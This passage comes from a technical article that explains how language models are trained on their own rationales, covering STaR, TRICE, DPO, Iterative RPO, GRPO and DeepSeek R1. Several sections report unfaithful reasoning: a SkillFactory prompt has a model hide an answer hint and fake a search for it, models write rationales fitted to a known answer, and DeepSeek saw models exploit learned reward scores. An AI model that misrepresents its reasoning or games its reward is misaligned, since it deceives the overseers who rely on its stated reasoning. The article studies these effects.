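| STaR | 53.5% | 60.1% |
| Human rationales | 58.6% | 73.8% |
| TRICE without wrong rationales | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| TRICE | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| TRICE, starting from human worked examples | 77.7% | 86.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9% | 87.0% |

Both TRICE and rejection sampling did far better than training on human rationales. Phan and colleagues suggest that imitation may emphasize style over substance, which is consistent with the results of the paraphrasing experiments by Ren and colleagues.

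Self-training does not always beat imitation, since STaR did worse. Phan and colleagues think the main reason is that STaR trains for many steps on one fixed set of rationales. The model memorises them, and because it always chooses the most probable token, it writes the same ones in the next round. Questions without a good rationale then tend to stay without one. At the end of training, STaR had valid rationales for only 80% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 99% for TRICE.

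There were direct signs of memorisation on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks. STaR's final training loss was below 0.06 nats for a whole rationale on every task, so the model would reproduce a typical training rationale word for word about 94% of the time. The GSM8K results also fit this explanation. Majority voting helps little when a model keeps writing the same thing, and it added only 7 points for STaR, compared with 15 for human rationales.

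Whether TRICE or rejection sampling is more accurate depends on the task. Rejection sampling had the higher final accuracy on GSM8K, although Phan and colleagues argue that it learns more slowly or ends up worse. On BIG-Bench Hard, where most tasks had only 150 training questions, TRICE scored 72.8%, rejection sampling 64.6% and STaR 62.0%.

These scores measure only the final answers. Phan and colleagues saw more correct answers reached by luck on BIG-Bench Hard than on GSM8K, because many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple choice. In one puzzle where loquats were the cheapest of three fruits, the model wrote that apples cost less than loquats but still chose the right option.

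### Rationales invented to fit a known answer

A model that is given the answer as a hint doesn't have to work it out and can write any rationale that ends with it. If the hint for the pen question is $4, the model may write the correct division, but "6 − 2 = 4" is shorter and passes the same check. Zelikman and colleagues hoped that knowing the answer would help the model reason backwards to a good explanation. In early tests, Singh and colleagues found that hints led to many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning, so they left hints out. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues found that filling TRICE's memory with hinted rationales made training slower and the results worse.

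Phan and colleagues also tried a variant in which a second model, the guide, saw the answer and learned to propose rationales. At first the rationales shrank until they were empty. Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the guide reasoned as the ordinary model did, mistakes included, and added the correct answer at the end. In a problem about renovating a house, it calculated a loss of $10,000 and then gave the reference answer, a profit of $70,000.

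They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In one run, the guide differed from the ordinary model by about 0.61 nats over the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the answer, so almost 99% of the effect of knowing the answer was in the answer itself. Checking answers cannot detect this, because every copied answer is correct.

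The best evidence on how hints affect training comes from *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 maths problems twice, once seeing only the problem and once also seeing the answer, with a request for reasoning that led to it. They kept only solutions with correct answers in both sets, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each.

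On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored 95.2% before training, 95.1% after training on the solutions written without hints, and 78.9% after training on the hinted ones. On the harder AIME problems, the two trained models scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively.

Much of the damage came from stating the answer too early. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of the hinted solutions and 27% of the others. Lee and colleagues trained one model on only the hinted solutions with an early answer, and it scored 64.2% on MATH-500. When they deleted only the line where the answer first appeared and trained again, the score rose to 88.8%. The habit carried over to new problems, where the model had no hint and any early answer was a guess. The model trained on the full hinted set also failed to finish more often, on 7.4% of problems compared with 0.4%.

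Showing the model the answer did less harm than asking it to argue towards that answer. When the prompt still included the answer but the model was instructed to derive the solution before stating the answer, the trained model scored 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%.

Hints did help in STaR, but the gain was mostly on multiple-choice questions, and Lee and colleagues found no penalty from hints on multiple-choice tests. STaR also uses hints only for questions the model has failed. When Lee and colleagues did the same, the model still scored 4.0 points lower than one trained only on solutions written without hints.

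A developer can also miss the harm done by hints, and conclude that they work, by comparing the model trained on hinted solutions only with the untrained model. One weaker model scored 79.6% before training, 82.4% after training on hinted solutions and 89.7% after training on unhinted ones.

Developers still use hints for questions that are otherwise too hard. *SkillFactory* (2025) describes a prompt that gives a Qwen model the answer as a hint and tells it never to mention the hint. It suggests that the model express doubt, say it should try again, and then reason towards that answer. A filter removes any response that contains the word "hint". A rationale written this way is unfaithful by design, because it describes a search that did not take place.

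Telling a model to hide the answer while it writes its reasoning can make the reasoning depend more on that answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence by how much more certain a model was about each next token when it could see the answer. On their scale, it rose from 47.5 to 52.5 when they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. They compare this to how people told not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one, but they did not test the cause.

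Training on hinted rationales cut Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 70.0% to 33.3%, and adding the instruction to hide the answer raised it only to 35.0%. Part of the drop came from the training data, which were general chat questions with little advanced maths. Peng and colleagues reached 40.0% by having the model first outline the types of step, without any values, and then write the rationale from the outline. Using a model trained to write such outlines raised the score to 44.2%.

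### Continuing from part of a reference solution

If a full reference solution exists, a developer can reveal part of the reasoning instead of the answer. But a model that always sees this reasoning in training comes to depend on it. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a model trained this way did slightly better than the comparison model when the test also supplied a correct rationale. With mismatched rationales, its score fell to 20.4, apparently because it followed the misleading text. The paper's proposed method gives hints only after the model has failed.

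In *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also help the model only after it fails. They show it the beginning of the reference solution, called a prefix, and let it write the rest. If the completed solution reaches the right answer, they train on it. If not, they train on the reference solution itself, much as TRICE falls back on its stored rationale.

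The difficulty is choosing how much to show. A long prefix makes success more likely, but most of the text is then in someone else's words. A short prefix leaves more to the model but often fails, and the reference takes its place. Wang and colleagues define the ideal training data as the model's own correct solutions, which is the distribution p(z | x, y) from the derivation above. They then calculate how far each choice of prefix is from this ideal, as a KL divergence:

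distance = ln(p / p_ref) − d · S + (1 − d) · ln(1 − d)

Here p is the model's success rate without help, p_ref is the probability that it would write the reference word for word, and d is the probability that it completes the prefix correctly in its own way. S is the negative log-probability of the rest of the reference given the prefix, so it is larger when that text is less expected. The last term is always between −0.37 and 0, so the best prefix is roughly the one with the largest d · S.

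We can use the person's explanation of the pens as the reference. Its probability is one in a million, so S is 13.8 nats when the model is given none of it. The values of S and d for the two partial prefixes below are made up for illustration.

| Part of the explanation shown | S | d | d · S | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 0.30 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| "Six pens is two lots of three," | 6.0 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
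| Everything up to "each lot is" | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 11.6 |
| All of it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 |

The short prefix comes closest to the ideal. The longer prefix succeeds more often, but it leaves the model almost nothing to write. With no prefix, the model fails 70% of the time, and training then uses the person's words.

In practice d is unknown and changes as the model learns, so Wang and colleagues choose among a few prefix lengths and use the outcomes to learn which work best across all questions. A success counts for more when the prefix left out more of the reference. They use the method during reinforcement learning, only on questions where eight ordinary attempts have all failed. With a success rate of 0.3, all eight attempts at the pen question would fail about 6% of the time.

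They tested the method on 150 questions from five maths competitions, allowing 12 attempts at each. Qwen3-4B solved 101 questions at least once after training with adaptive prefixes, 96 after standard reinforcement learning, and 85 after training in which the reference solution replaced one of the model's failed attempts. The last result is further evidence that correct solutions can be poor training data when the model didn't write them.

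The new method's advantage over other ways of using a prefix is less certain. With the same model, it solved 101 questions, and an earlier method that also continues from prefixes solved 100. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the new method solved 105 and the best competing methods solved 101.

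## Training on pairs of better and worse rationales

Self-training uses only the rationales that reach the right answer and discards the others. Training on preference pairs uses the failed rationales too. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same question, a winner and a loser, and training increases the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

The standard loss for such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They designed it for human judgements of which of two responses is better. When a question has a reference answer, a program can make that judgement instead by choosing a response with the right answer over one with a wrong answer.

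### The DPO objective and its optimum

DPO starts from a common goal in reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the starting model. Training keeps a frozen copy of that model for comparison, usually called the reference model. Let o be a whole output (the rationale and answer together), and let p_old be the frozen copy's probabilities. The goal is to maximise

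E[R(o)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_old)

The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, and β sets the penalty for moving. The model that does best on this objective is

p*(o | x) = p_old(o | x) · exp(R(o) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each output's old probability by exp(R/β) and divides by Z(x) so that the results add up to one. Solving it for the reward gives R(o) = β · ln(p*(o | x) / p_old(o | x)) + β · ln Z(x). Substituting this into the goal turns it into β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p*). Training can't change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum.

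In the pen example, setting β to 1 multiplies the probabilities of the two rationales that reach $4 by e, or about 2.72, and leaves the probability of the one that reaches 12 unchanged. Dividing by the total then gives the sound rationale a probability of 0.36, the lucky one 0.18 and the wrong one 0.46. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the wrong rationale's probability falls almost to zero. The sound rationale is still only twice as likely as the lucky one, which matters for faithfulness, as a later section explains.

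Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, because it is a sum over every possible text. DPO avoids it by comparing two outputs. Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the winner beats the loser with probability σ(R_w − R_l), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). Z(x) is the same for both outputs, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The loss for a pair is then

−ln σ(β · [ln(p(w) / p_old(w)) − ln(p(l) / p_old(l))])

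The expression in square brackets, the margin, measures how much more the winner's log-probability has risen since the start of training than the loser's. Training on this loss requires no separate reward model and no new samples. Pairs that the model already separates well have little effect, because each pair's update is proportional to σ(−β · margin). Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

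The Bradley–Terry assumption fits automatic checking poorly. With rewards of 1 and 0, it gives the better output only a 73% chance of winning, but a program that checks answers picks the correct one every time. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and training can go well past the optimum above.

### Iterative RPO

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied DPO to rationales in repeated rounds. Their method, Iterative RPO, works like this on GSM8K:

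1. The model writes 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems.
2. A program sorts them into right and wrong by comparing the final answers with the reference answers. The human solution joins the right ones, so that every problem has at least one possible winner.
3. The program forms 10 pairs per problem, each with a right solution as the winner and a wrong one as the loser. It skips problems with no wrong solutions.
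4. Training reduces the DPO loss plus a second term, the negative log-probability of the winner divided by its length in tokens.
5. The new model writes the solutions for the next round and also serves as the reference model.

Pang and colleagues ran four rounds with the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a model from 2023.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-chat | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
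| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 63.5% |
| STaR, one round | 65.2% |
| Iterative RPO, one round | 73.1% |
| Iterative RPO, two rounds | 78.0% |
| Iterative RPO, three rounds | 81.1% |
| Iterative RPO, four rounds | 81.6% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.7% on GSM8K for Qwen3-32B before any further training. But the comparison between methods is still useful because every row starts from the same model and uses the same training problems.

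Imitating human solutions added 8 points, and four rounds of Iterative RPO added 26. The method isn't completely free of human text, since human solutions could appear as the better rationale in a pair. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with no human rationales, it still raised accuracy from 77.8% to 86.7% in three rounds. As with STaR's multiple-choice questions, some of the rationales marked as better probably reached the right answer by luck.

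Much of the improvement seems to come from including the losing rationales in training. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only the winning rationales, the losing ones also became more probable and stayed almost as probable as the winning ones, since a wrong solution usually shares its format, vocabulary and many of its steps with a right one. Training with both DPO and the likelihood term made the winning rationales more probable and the losing ones less probable.

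### Why the likelihood term matters

Plain DPO used the same pairs as the first round of Iterative RPO but scored 11 points lower. On MATH, a set of competition problems, plain DPO left accuracy almost unchanged (12.5% to 12.4%), while one round with the likelihood term raised it to 17.7%. Fine-tuning on the better rationales before plain DPO lowered accuracy to 10.5%.

The reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the margin, which is the change in the winner's log-probability minus the change in the loser's. Suppose β is 0.1. At the start the margin is zero and the loss is −ln σ(0), or 0.693. If training raises the winner's log-probability by 1 and lowers the loser's by 3, the margin is 4 and the loss is −ln σ(0.4), or 0.513. The margin and loss are the same if training instead lowers the winner's log-probability by 1 and the loser's by 5.

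The two outcomes are very different in the pens example. In the table, the winner is the sound rationale, assumed to be ten tokens long, and the loser is "6 × 2 = 12".

| | Before training | Winner +1, loser −3 | Winner −1, loser −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the winner | 0.200 | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| Probability of the loser | 0.700 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Probability of everything else | 0.100 | 0.421 | 0.922 |
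| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Likelihood term | 0.161 | 0.061 | 0.261 |
| Sum | 0.854 | 0.574 | 0.774 |

In the last column, the model has nearly stopped making its old mistake, but also nearly stopped writing the sound rationale. Most of its probability has moved to text outside the pair, which the DPO loss ignores. That text might be the lucky subtraction or nonsense. Only the likelihood term separates the two outcomes, and it clearly favours the first.

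Pang and colleagues saw this problem on GSM8K, where the winners' log-probability fell during plain DPO even as the margin grew. It rose when they added the likelihood term. Researchers call the fall likelihood displacement. Each DPO update pushes the winner's probability up, but the model uses the same parameters for both texts, so pushing the loser's probability down can also lower that of similar text. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that recent work links displacement to pairs whose members are similar, and still calls it a critical issue. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) says that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both members towards zero.

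The likelihood term made no noticeable difference in the experiments on general instructions described next. Pang and colleagues were also unsure whether it is necessary when another model has written the pairs.

### Judging the response without the thought

Many requests, such as writing a poem or giving health advice, have no reference answer. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) extends preference pairs to these tasks with a method called Thought Preference Optimization (TPO). The model is prompted to write its thoughts and then a response. A program passes only the response to a separate judge model, which scores its quality. Out of eight attempts, the one with the highest-scoring response becomes the winner and the one with the lowest-scoring response becomes the loser. DPO then trains the model on the full text of both, including the thoughts.

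The judge sees only the response, so a thought can affect the score only through the response that follows it. According to the paper, no available judge could assess thoughts, and rewarding the response directly may work best because the goal is a better response. This design also keeps the model from raising its score by writing thoughts that merely look good to the judge.

The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used up to four rounds, each with 5,000 new instructions. The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares responses to everyday requests. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins, corrected for response length.

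| Model | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training, direct response | 24.9% |
| Before training, with a general request for thoughts | 17.3% |
| After training without thoughts | 48.4% |
| After TPO | 52.5% |

Asking for thoughts made the untrained model worse. The 52.5% run used a more specific prompt, which asked the model to write a draft and evaluate it, and started even lower, at 16.4%. After one round of training it was still behind the model trained without thoughts (31.0% against 37.6%), but it overtook that model in the second round.

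Most of the improvement over the original model came from preference training itself, since the same training without thoughts gained 23.5 points. The advantage from thoughts also looks larger in the table than it is, because the table shows each method's best round. TPO reached 52.5% in its third round but fell to 50.8% in the fourth, when training without thoughts reached 48.4%.

In one example from the paper, the trained model was asked for the smallest breed of dog. It drafted a correct answer, the Chihuahua, then wrote that it could add interesting facts to make the response more engaging. Its final response gave a typical height of 15 to 23 cm and added that exceptional dogs can be as small as 25 cm. A judge that rewards engaging responses may well reinforce this kind of thought, even when the added fact is wrong.

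### Whole rationales or single steps

A pair of whole rationales doesn't identify which step went wrong. Suppose the better rationale is "6 / 3 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4" and the worse one is "6 / 3 = 2, 2 × 2 = 5". The tokens before the last one add the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancel in the margin, so DPO trains only the choice between 4 and 5 and gives the correct division no credit. If the two rationales instead differ from the first word, DPO lowers the probability of every step in the worse one, including the correct steps.

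*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) makes a separate pair for each step. The model proposes ten possible next steps and judges whether each is likely to help. The search keeps the best five and repeats until it reaches an answer. Each step on the final path becomes a winner, and the alternatives at the same point become losers. Both members of a pair follow the same earlier steps, so the model also learns from the initial choice to divide.

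Because the model judges its own steps, this method needs no reference answers but can reinforce the model's misjudgements. Across seven question sets on general knowledge, fact-checking and arithmetic, Mistral-7B averaged 49.1% after training on step pairs and 45.8% after imitating the selected paths. Running the search at test time gave 47.8% and took far longer per question. On one set, Zhang and colleagues also tried training on pairs of whole paths, which did worse than imitation. The openings shared by the paired paths made up 28% of the text.

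The SteadyThought method builds pairs from units larger than steps. Reasoning models often find a good approach and abandon it for another, which wastes text and sometimes leads them to miss the right answer. The method finds these switches by looking for phrases such as "alternatively" and for places where the model is very uncertain about the next token. It then makes the model continue its earlier approach by reducing the probability of words such as "wait" and "but" to nearly zero. If this continuation reaches the right answer, it becomes the winner, and the original text after the switch becomes the loser. The loser may also end in the right answer, so these pairs mainly teach the model to finish a promising line of thought.

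Peng and colleagues tested whole responses and thought-level pairs with two losses, DPO and a loss that uses no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens so that long texts don't dominate. The results below are for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens used | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 4,724 | 62.1% | 10,895 |
| DPO, whole responses | 91.8% | 4,495 | 60.8% | 10,812 |
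| DPO, thought-level pairs | 92.8% | 4,594 | 60.0% | 10,628 |
| Averaged loss, whole responses | 93.6% | 2,908 | 60.8% | 9,151 |
| Averaged loss, thought-level pairs | 93.4% | 2,139 | 64.6% | 7,640 |

Thought-level pairs made little difference with DPO. With the averaged loss, they cut the text by another quarter on MATH-500 at about the same accuracy. The AIME test has only 30 problems, which the model attempted eight times each, so the difference between 60.8% and 64.6% is about nine attempts out of 240. The reduction in text is therefore better established than the gain in accuracy.

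A model that learns to persist with an approach might also persist with a wrong one. To check, Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B openings in which the first approach was wrong and had it continue. It recovered in 23.5% of cases before training and 26.6% afterwards, so training did not make it more likely to stick with a wrong approach.

### Where the loser comes from

Iterative RPO uses mistakes the model makes itself, whereas *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) creates them from human GSM8K solutions. It takes each step of a solution as the winner and replaces the digits with random ones to make the loser. Falcon2-11B scored 54.7% before training, 55.4% after imitating the human steps and 58.9% after DPO on these pairs. With three corrupted versions of each step, it reached 59.3%.

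Training against steps with random digits teaches a narrow skill. It also improved results on a set of algebra problems, but not on ARC, where few questions require arithmetic. When a weaker model, Llama-7B, wrote the losing steps, the ARC score rose from 76.1% to 77.1%, but the gain on GSM8K was smaller. A weak model sometimes writes a correct step, so Lahlou and colleagues corrupted the digits in its steps as well. All these pairs still need human solutions as the winning examples.

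Developers can also build pairs without checking any answers, by taking the preferred rationale from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly released model, describes pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred rationale and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found that a pair can be useful even when its winner is weak. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs in which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the winner and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the loser. Imitating the winners made Nemotron worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as training on right and wrong solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. A model can apparently learn what to avoid from the loser even when the winner isn't worth copying.

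Lee and colleagues also tested pairs with all four combinations of right and wrong answers, using the same model to write both rationales. Preferring a right answer to a wrong one, as is usual, worked best. But every combination, even preferring a wrong answer to a right one, improved average maths accuracy, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That doesn't explain the reversed pairs well, because rationales that end in a wrong answer should usually contain more faulty steps, so some of the gain probably has nothing to do with which rationale is better.

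They have stronger evidence for selecting pairs by the quality of their steps. A judge model rated how well each step followed from the one before, and training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in this rating worked at least as well as training on all 16,500.

### Preference pairs in legal reasoning

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LegalDrill*, used pairs to train small models that can read confidential legal documents on local machines. Their method has a larger teacher model write both members of each pair:

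1. The small model answers legal questions and explains its reasoning.
2. An auditing model diagnoses each mistake and turns it into a general instruction, such as to ignore the time frame when calculating a limitation period.
3. The teacher follows that instruction on a new case, which produces a deliberately flawed rationale. It then writes a corrected one.
4. The small model rates both. The developers keep the pair only if the model has more confidence in the flawed rationale.
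5. The small model first imitates the corrected rationales, then trains on the pairs with DPO.

The worse rationales are more relevant than randomly corrupted ones because they contain mistakes typical of the small model. Li and colleagues found that adding DPO gave higher accuracy than imitation alone. They tested the models on yes-or-no questions and had a separate model, Qwen3-8B, check the reasoning for errors. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen teacher.

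| Test | Right answers, before and after | Reasoning with no error found, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer contracts | 79% → 96% | 70% → 89% |
| Other contracts | 87% → 93% | 81% → 83% |
| Applying a statute | 66% → 73% | 37% → 42% |
| Privacy policies | 47% → 85% | 30% → 59% |

The two measures can differ widely. On privacy policies, at least 26% of the trained model's outputs had the right answer but reasoning that the checker faulted. This is an estimate, because the checker is a fairly small model. The choice of teacher also matters. With GPT-4o as the teacher, accuracy on privacy policies reached only 60%.

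### Practical faults and their signs

A question yields no pair of right and wrong answers if the model always succeeds or always fails. With 30 samples, a question the model gets right 99% of the time has a 74% chance of producing no wrong answer, and one it gets right 1% of the time has the same chance of producing no right answer. As Llama 2 improved on ARC, its training set shrank from about 20,000 pairs in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had to skip roughly half of the maths questions in each batch for the same reason. Pang and colleagues made sampling more random in later rounds to get more wrong answers, but adding new, harder questions is a more lasting solution.

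Length can distort training because some judges prefer longer responses, which teaches the model to write more. In *Thinking LLMs*, responses grew by about 15% in one round without a correction. *Thinking LLMs* corrected for this by subtracting a length penalty from each score, just large enough that winning responses were on average no longer than losing ones.

The DPO loss is also sensitive to length because it sums changes in log-probability over all tokens. If each token's log-probability changes by 0.01 nats, the total changes by 1 nat for a 100-token text and by 10 nats for a 1,000-token text. The longer text can therefore dominate the margin, which Peng and colleagues suspect is why DPO did so little to shorten reasoning in their experiments. A developer can detect both problems by comparing the lengths of winners and losers before training and tracking the length of new outputs in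 each round.

Pairs can also damage skills they rarely cover. Only 2.2% of the TPO training instructions involved maths. When told to give only the answer, the original model solved 69.7% of GSM8K problems, and the model trained without thoughts solved 51.3%. The TPO models did even worse. The training loss and the judge's scores can both keep improving while this happens, so the damage shows up only as a falling score on a separate test.

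Gains shrink with each round. The four rounds of Iterative RPO on GSM8K added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points, and most of LegalDrill's improvement came in the first one or two rounds. In Iterative RPO, a second round still helped more than training on more pairs from the same model. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, while a second round gave 78.0%.

Fresh samples probably explain much of that difference, because old pairs show mistakes that the model may no longer make. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this by varying how often they generated pairs with the latest version of the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4% on MATH-500 before training and 53.7% after DPO on pairs generated entirely in advance. Switching to the latest version every 100 updates raised the score to 58.9%. Switching after every update gave about the same result, so a developer can get most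 of the benefit of fresh samples without generating new ones at every step.

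## Reinforcement learning and the choice of reward

Preference pairs work best when a recent version of the model has written them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new rationales for each round of updates, and training uses each one's score directly instead of forming pairs. The main decision is then what to score. A program can check a short answer, but proofs and long explanations have no simple check, so researchers have tried rewarding rationales that make the reference answer more probable.

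### The policy gradient

As before, let o be a whole output and R(o) its reward. The average reward is the sum of p(o | x) · R(o) over all outputs, and its gradient is

∇E[R(o)] = Σ_o R(o) · ∇p(o | x) = E[R(o) · ∇ log p(o | x)]

The second step replaces ∇p with p · ∇ log p, as in the derivation of self-training. The result is called the policy gradient, because a system that chooses actions is usually called a "policy" in reinforcement learning. To estimate it, developers sample several outputs and apply an imitation update for each, weighted by its reward. If the reward is always 1 or 0, this amounts to self-training on fresh samples, because correct outputs become more probable and wrong ones have no weight.

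Wrong outputs start to matter when we subtract a baseline from every reward. The result, called the advantage, is negative for outputs that score below the baseline, and training makes those less probable. A baseline that doesn't depend on the output itself works like the control variate in TRICE. The leave-one-out baseline is the average reward of the other samples for the same question. With G samples, the advantage of sample i is

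A_i = R_i − (1 / (G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, trained a small Qwen model with and without this baseline. Without it, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, stopped rising early and ended more than 3% lower.

DeepSeek trained its R1 models with a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, define it, the advantage is

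A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model answers the pen question ten times and the samples match its probabilities exactly. The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.458.

| Rationale | Samples | Reward | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage | GRPO total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
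| 6 / 3 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 | 1 | +0.78 | +1.53 | +3.06 |
| 6 − 2 = 4 | 1 | 1 | +0.78 | +1.53 | +1.53 |
| 6 × 2 = 12 | 7 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.65 | −4.58 |

Training reinforces the lucky subtraction as strongly as each of the sound samples. The sound rationale gains more in total only because the model wrote it twice. In a simplified model with a separate score for each text, the sound rationale's score would rise twice as much as the lucky one's, so its lead would grow. Filtering, by contrast, keeps the ratio at two to one. But if the lucky rationale had been more common at the start, its lead would have grown instead.

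Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If only one sample in ten is correct, that sample's GRPO advantage is +3.0. For large groups, the division multiplies a question's gradient by 1 / √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. A question with a success rate of 0.01 gets about 10 times the weight it would have under plain reward, while the logarithm of the success rate would give it 100 times the weight. GRPO gives the same extra weight to questions with a success rate of 0.99, but the logarithm gives them almost none. Davis and Recht showed that the objective behind GRPO is the arcsine of the square root of the success rate.

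The full method also limits how far the model can move. Sampling is slow, so developers often make several updates with one batch of outputs, and the model that wrote them gradually falls out of date. Let ρ_i be the probability of output i under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO maximises

(1 / G) · Σ_i min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · KL(p ‖ p_old)

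The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a correct output more than 20% more probable does not increase the objective any further until the next batch. The last term is a penalty, also used in DPO, for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek kept both limits loose. In the first of R1's two rounds of reinforcement learning, ε was 10, so an output had to become eleven times as probable before the clip took effect, and the latest model replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

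GRPO is a simpler version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model of similar size to predict the final reward from an unfinished output. According to the supplement to the DeepSeek paper, this prediction is hard for long rationales because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a test on competition maths, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did almost as well.

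### What R1-Zero learned without reference explanations

R1-Zero is the clearest large test of this approach. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on web pages and books. They did not first train it to imitate human reasoning, because they suspected that human patterns would limit what the model tried. They gave equal weight to the rewards described earlier for correct answers and for the tags around the reasoning. They did not use a trained model to score answers to reasoning tasks, because they had seen models learn to exploit such scores during long training.

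At each step, the model wrote 16 outputs for each of 32 questions drawn from maths, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The 22,000 science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess had at least a one-in-eight chance of earning the full accuracy reward.

During 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote reached 86.7%. On the hardest of the MATH set's five levels, it rose from about 55% to about 90%. The run took about 198 hours on 512 processors. DeepSeek put the rental cost at $202,000, excluding the cost of the base model.

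The rationales also became much longer, and words associated with checking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues describe this as the model developing its own strategies. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point, so the higher limit may account for some of the later change. The word counts also don't show whether the checking affected the answers.

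According to the supplement, the training data for R1-Zero's base model contained a lot of mathematical text and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning made the successful ones more common. The experiment shows that a model can improve greatly without anyone supplying explanations during fine-tuning, but explanations in the earlier training may still have been necessary.

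### Why DeepSeek put supervised data back

R1-Zero's rationales were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also weak outside reasoning tasks, with a win rate of only 24.7% on AlpacaEval. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, starting again from the base model:

1. Fine-tune on thousands of readable rationales.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks.
3. Use the resulting model to write a large new training set, and fine-tune the base model on it together with other data.
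4. Apply reinforcement learning to both reasoning and general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero wrote most of the reasoning in the readable rationales used in stage 1, and people mostly contributed the style. A program kept R1-Zero's outputs that had correct answers and a readable format. People rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using those as examples, and people checked the results. This fits the earlier finding that models learned more from human solutions after a model had reworded them.

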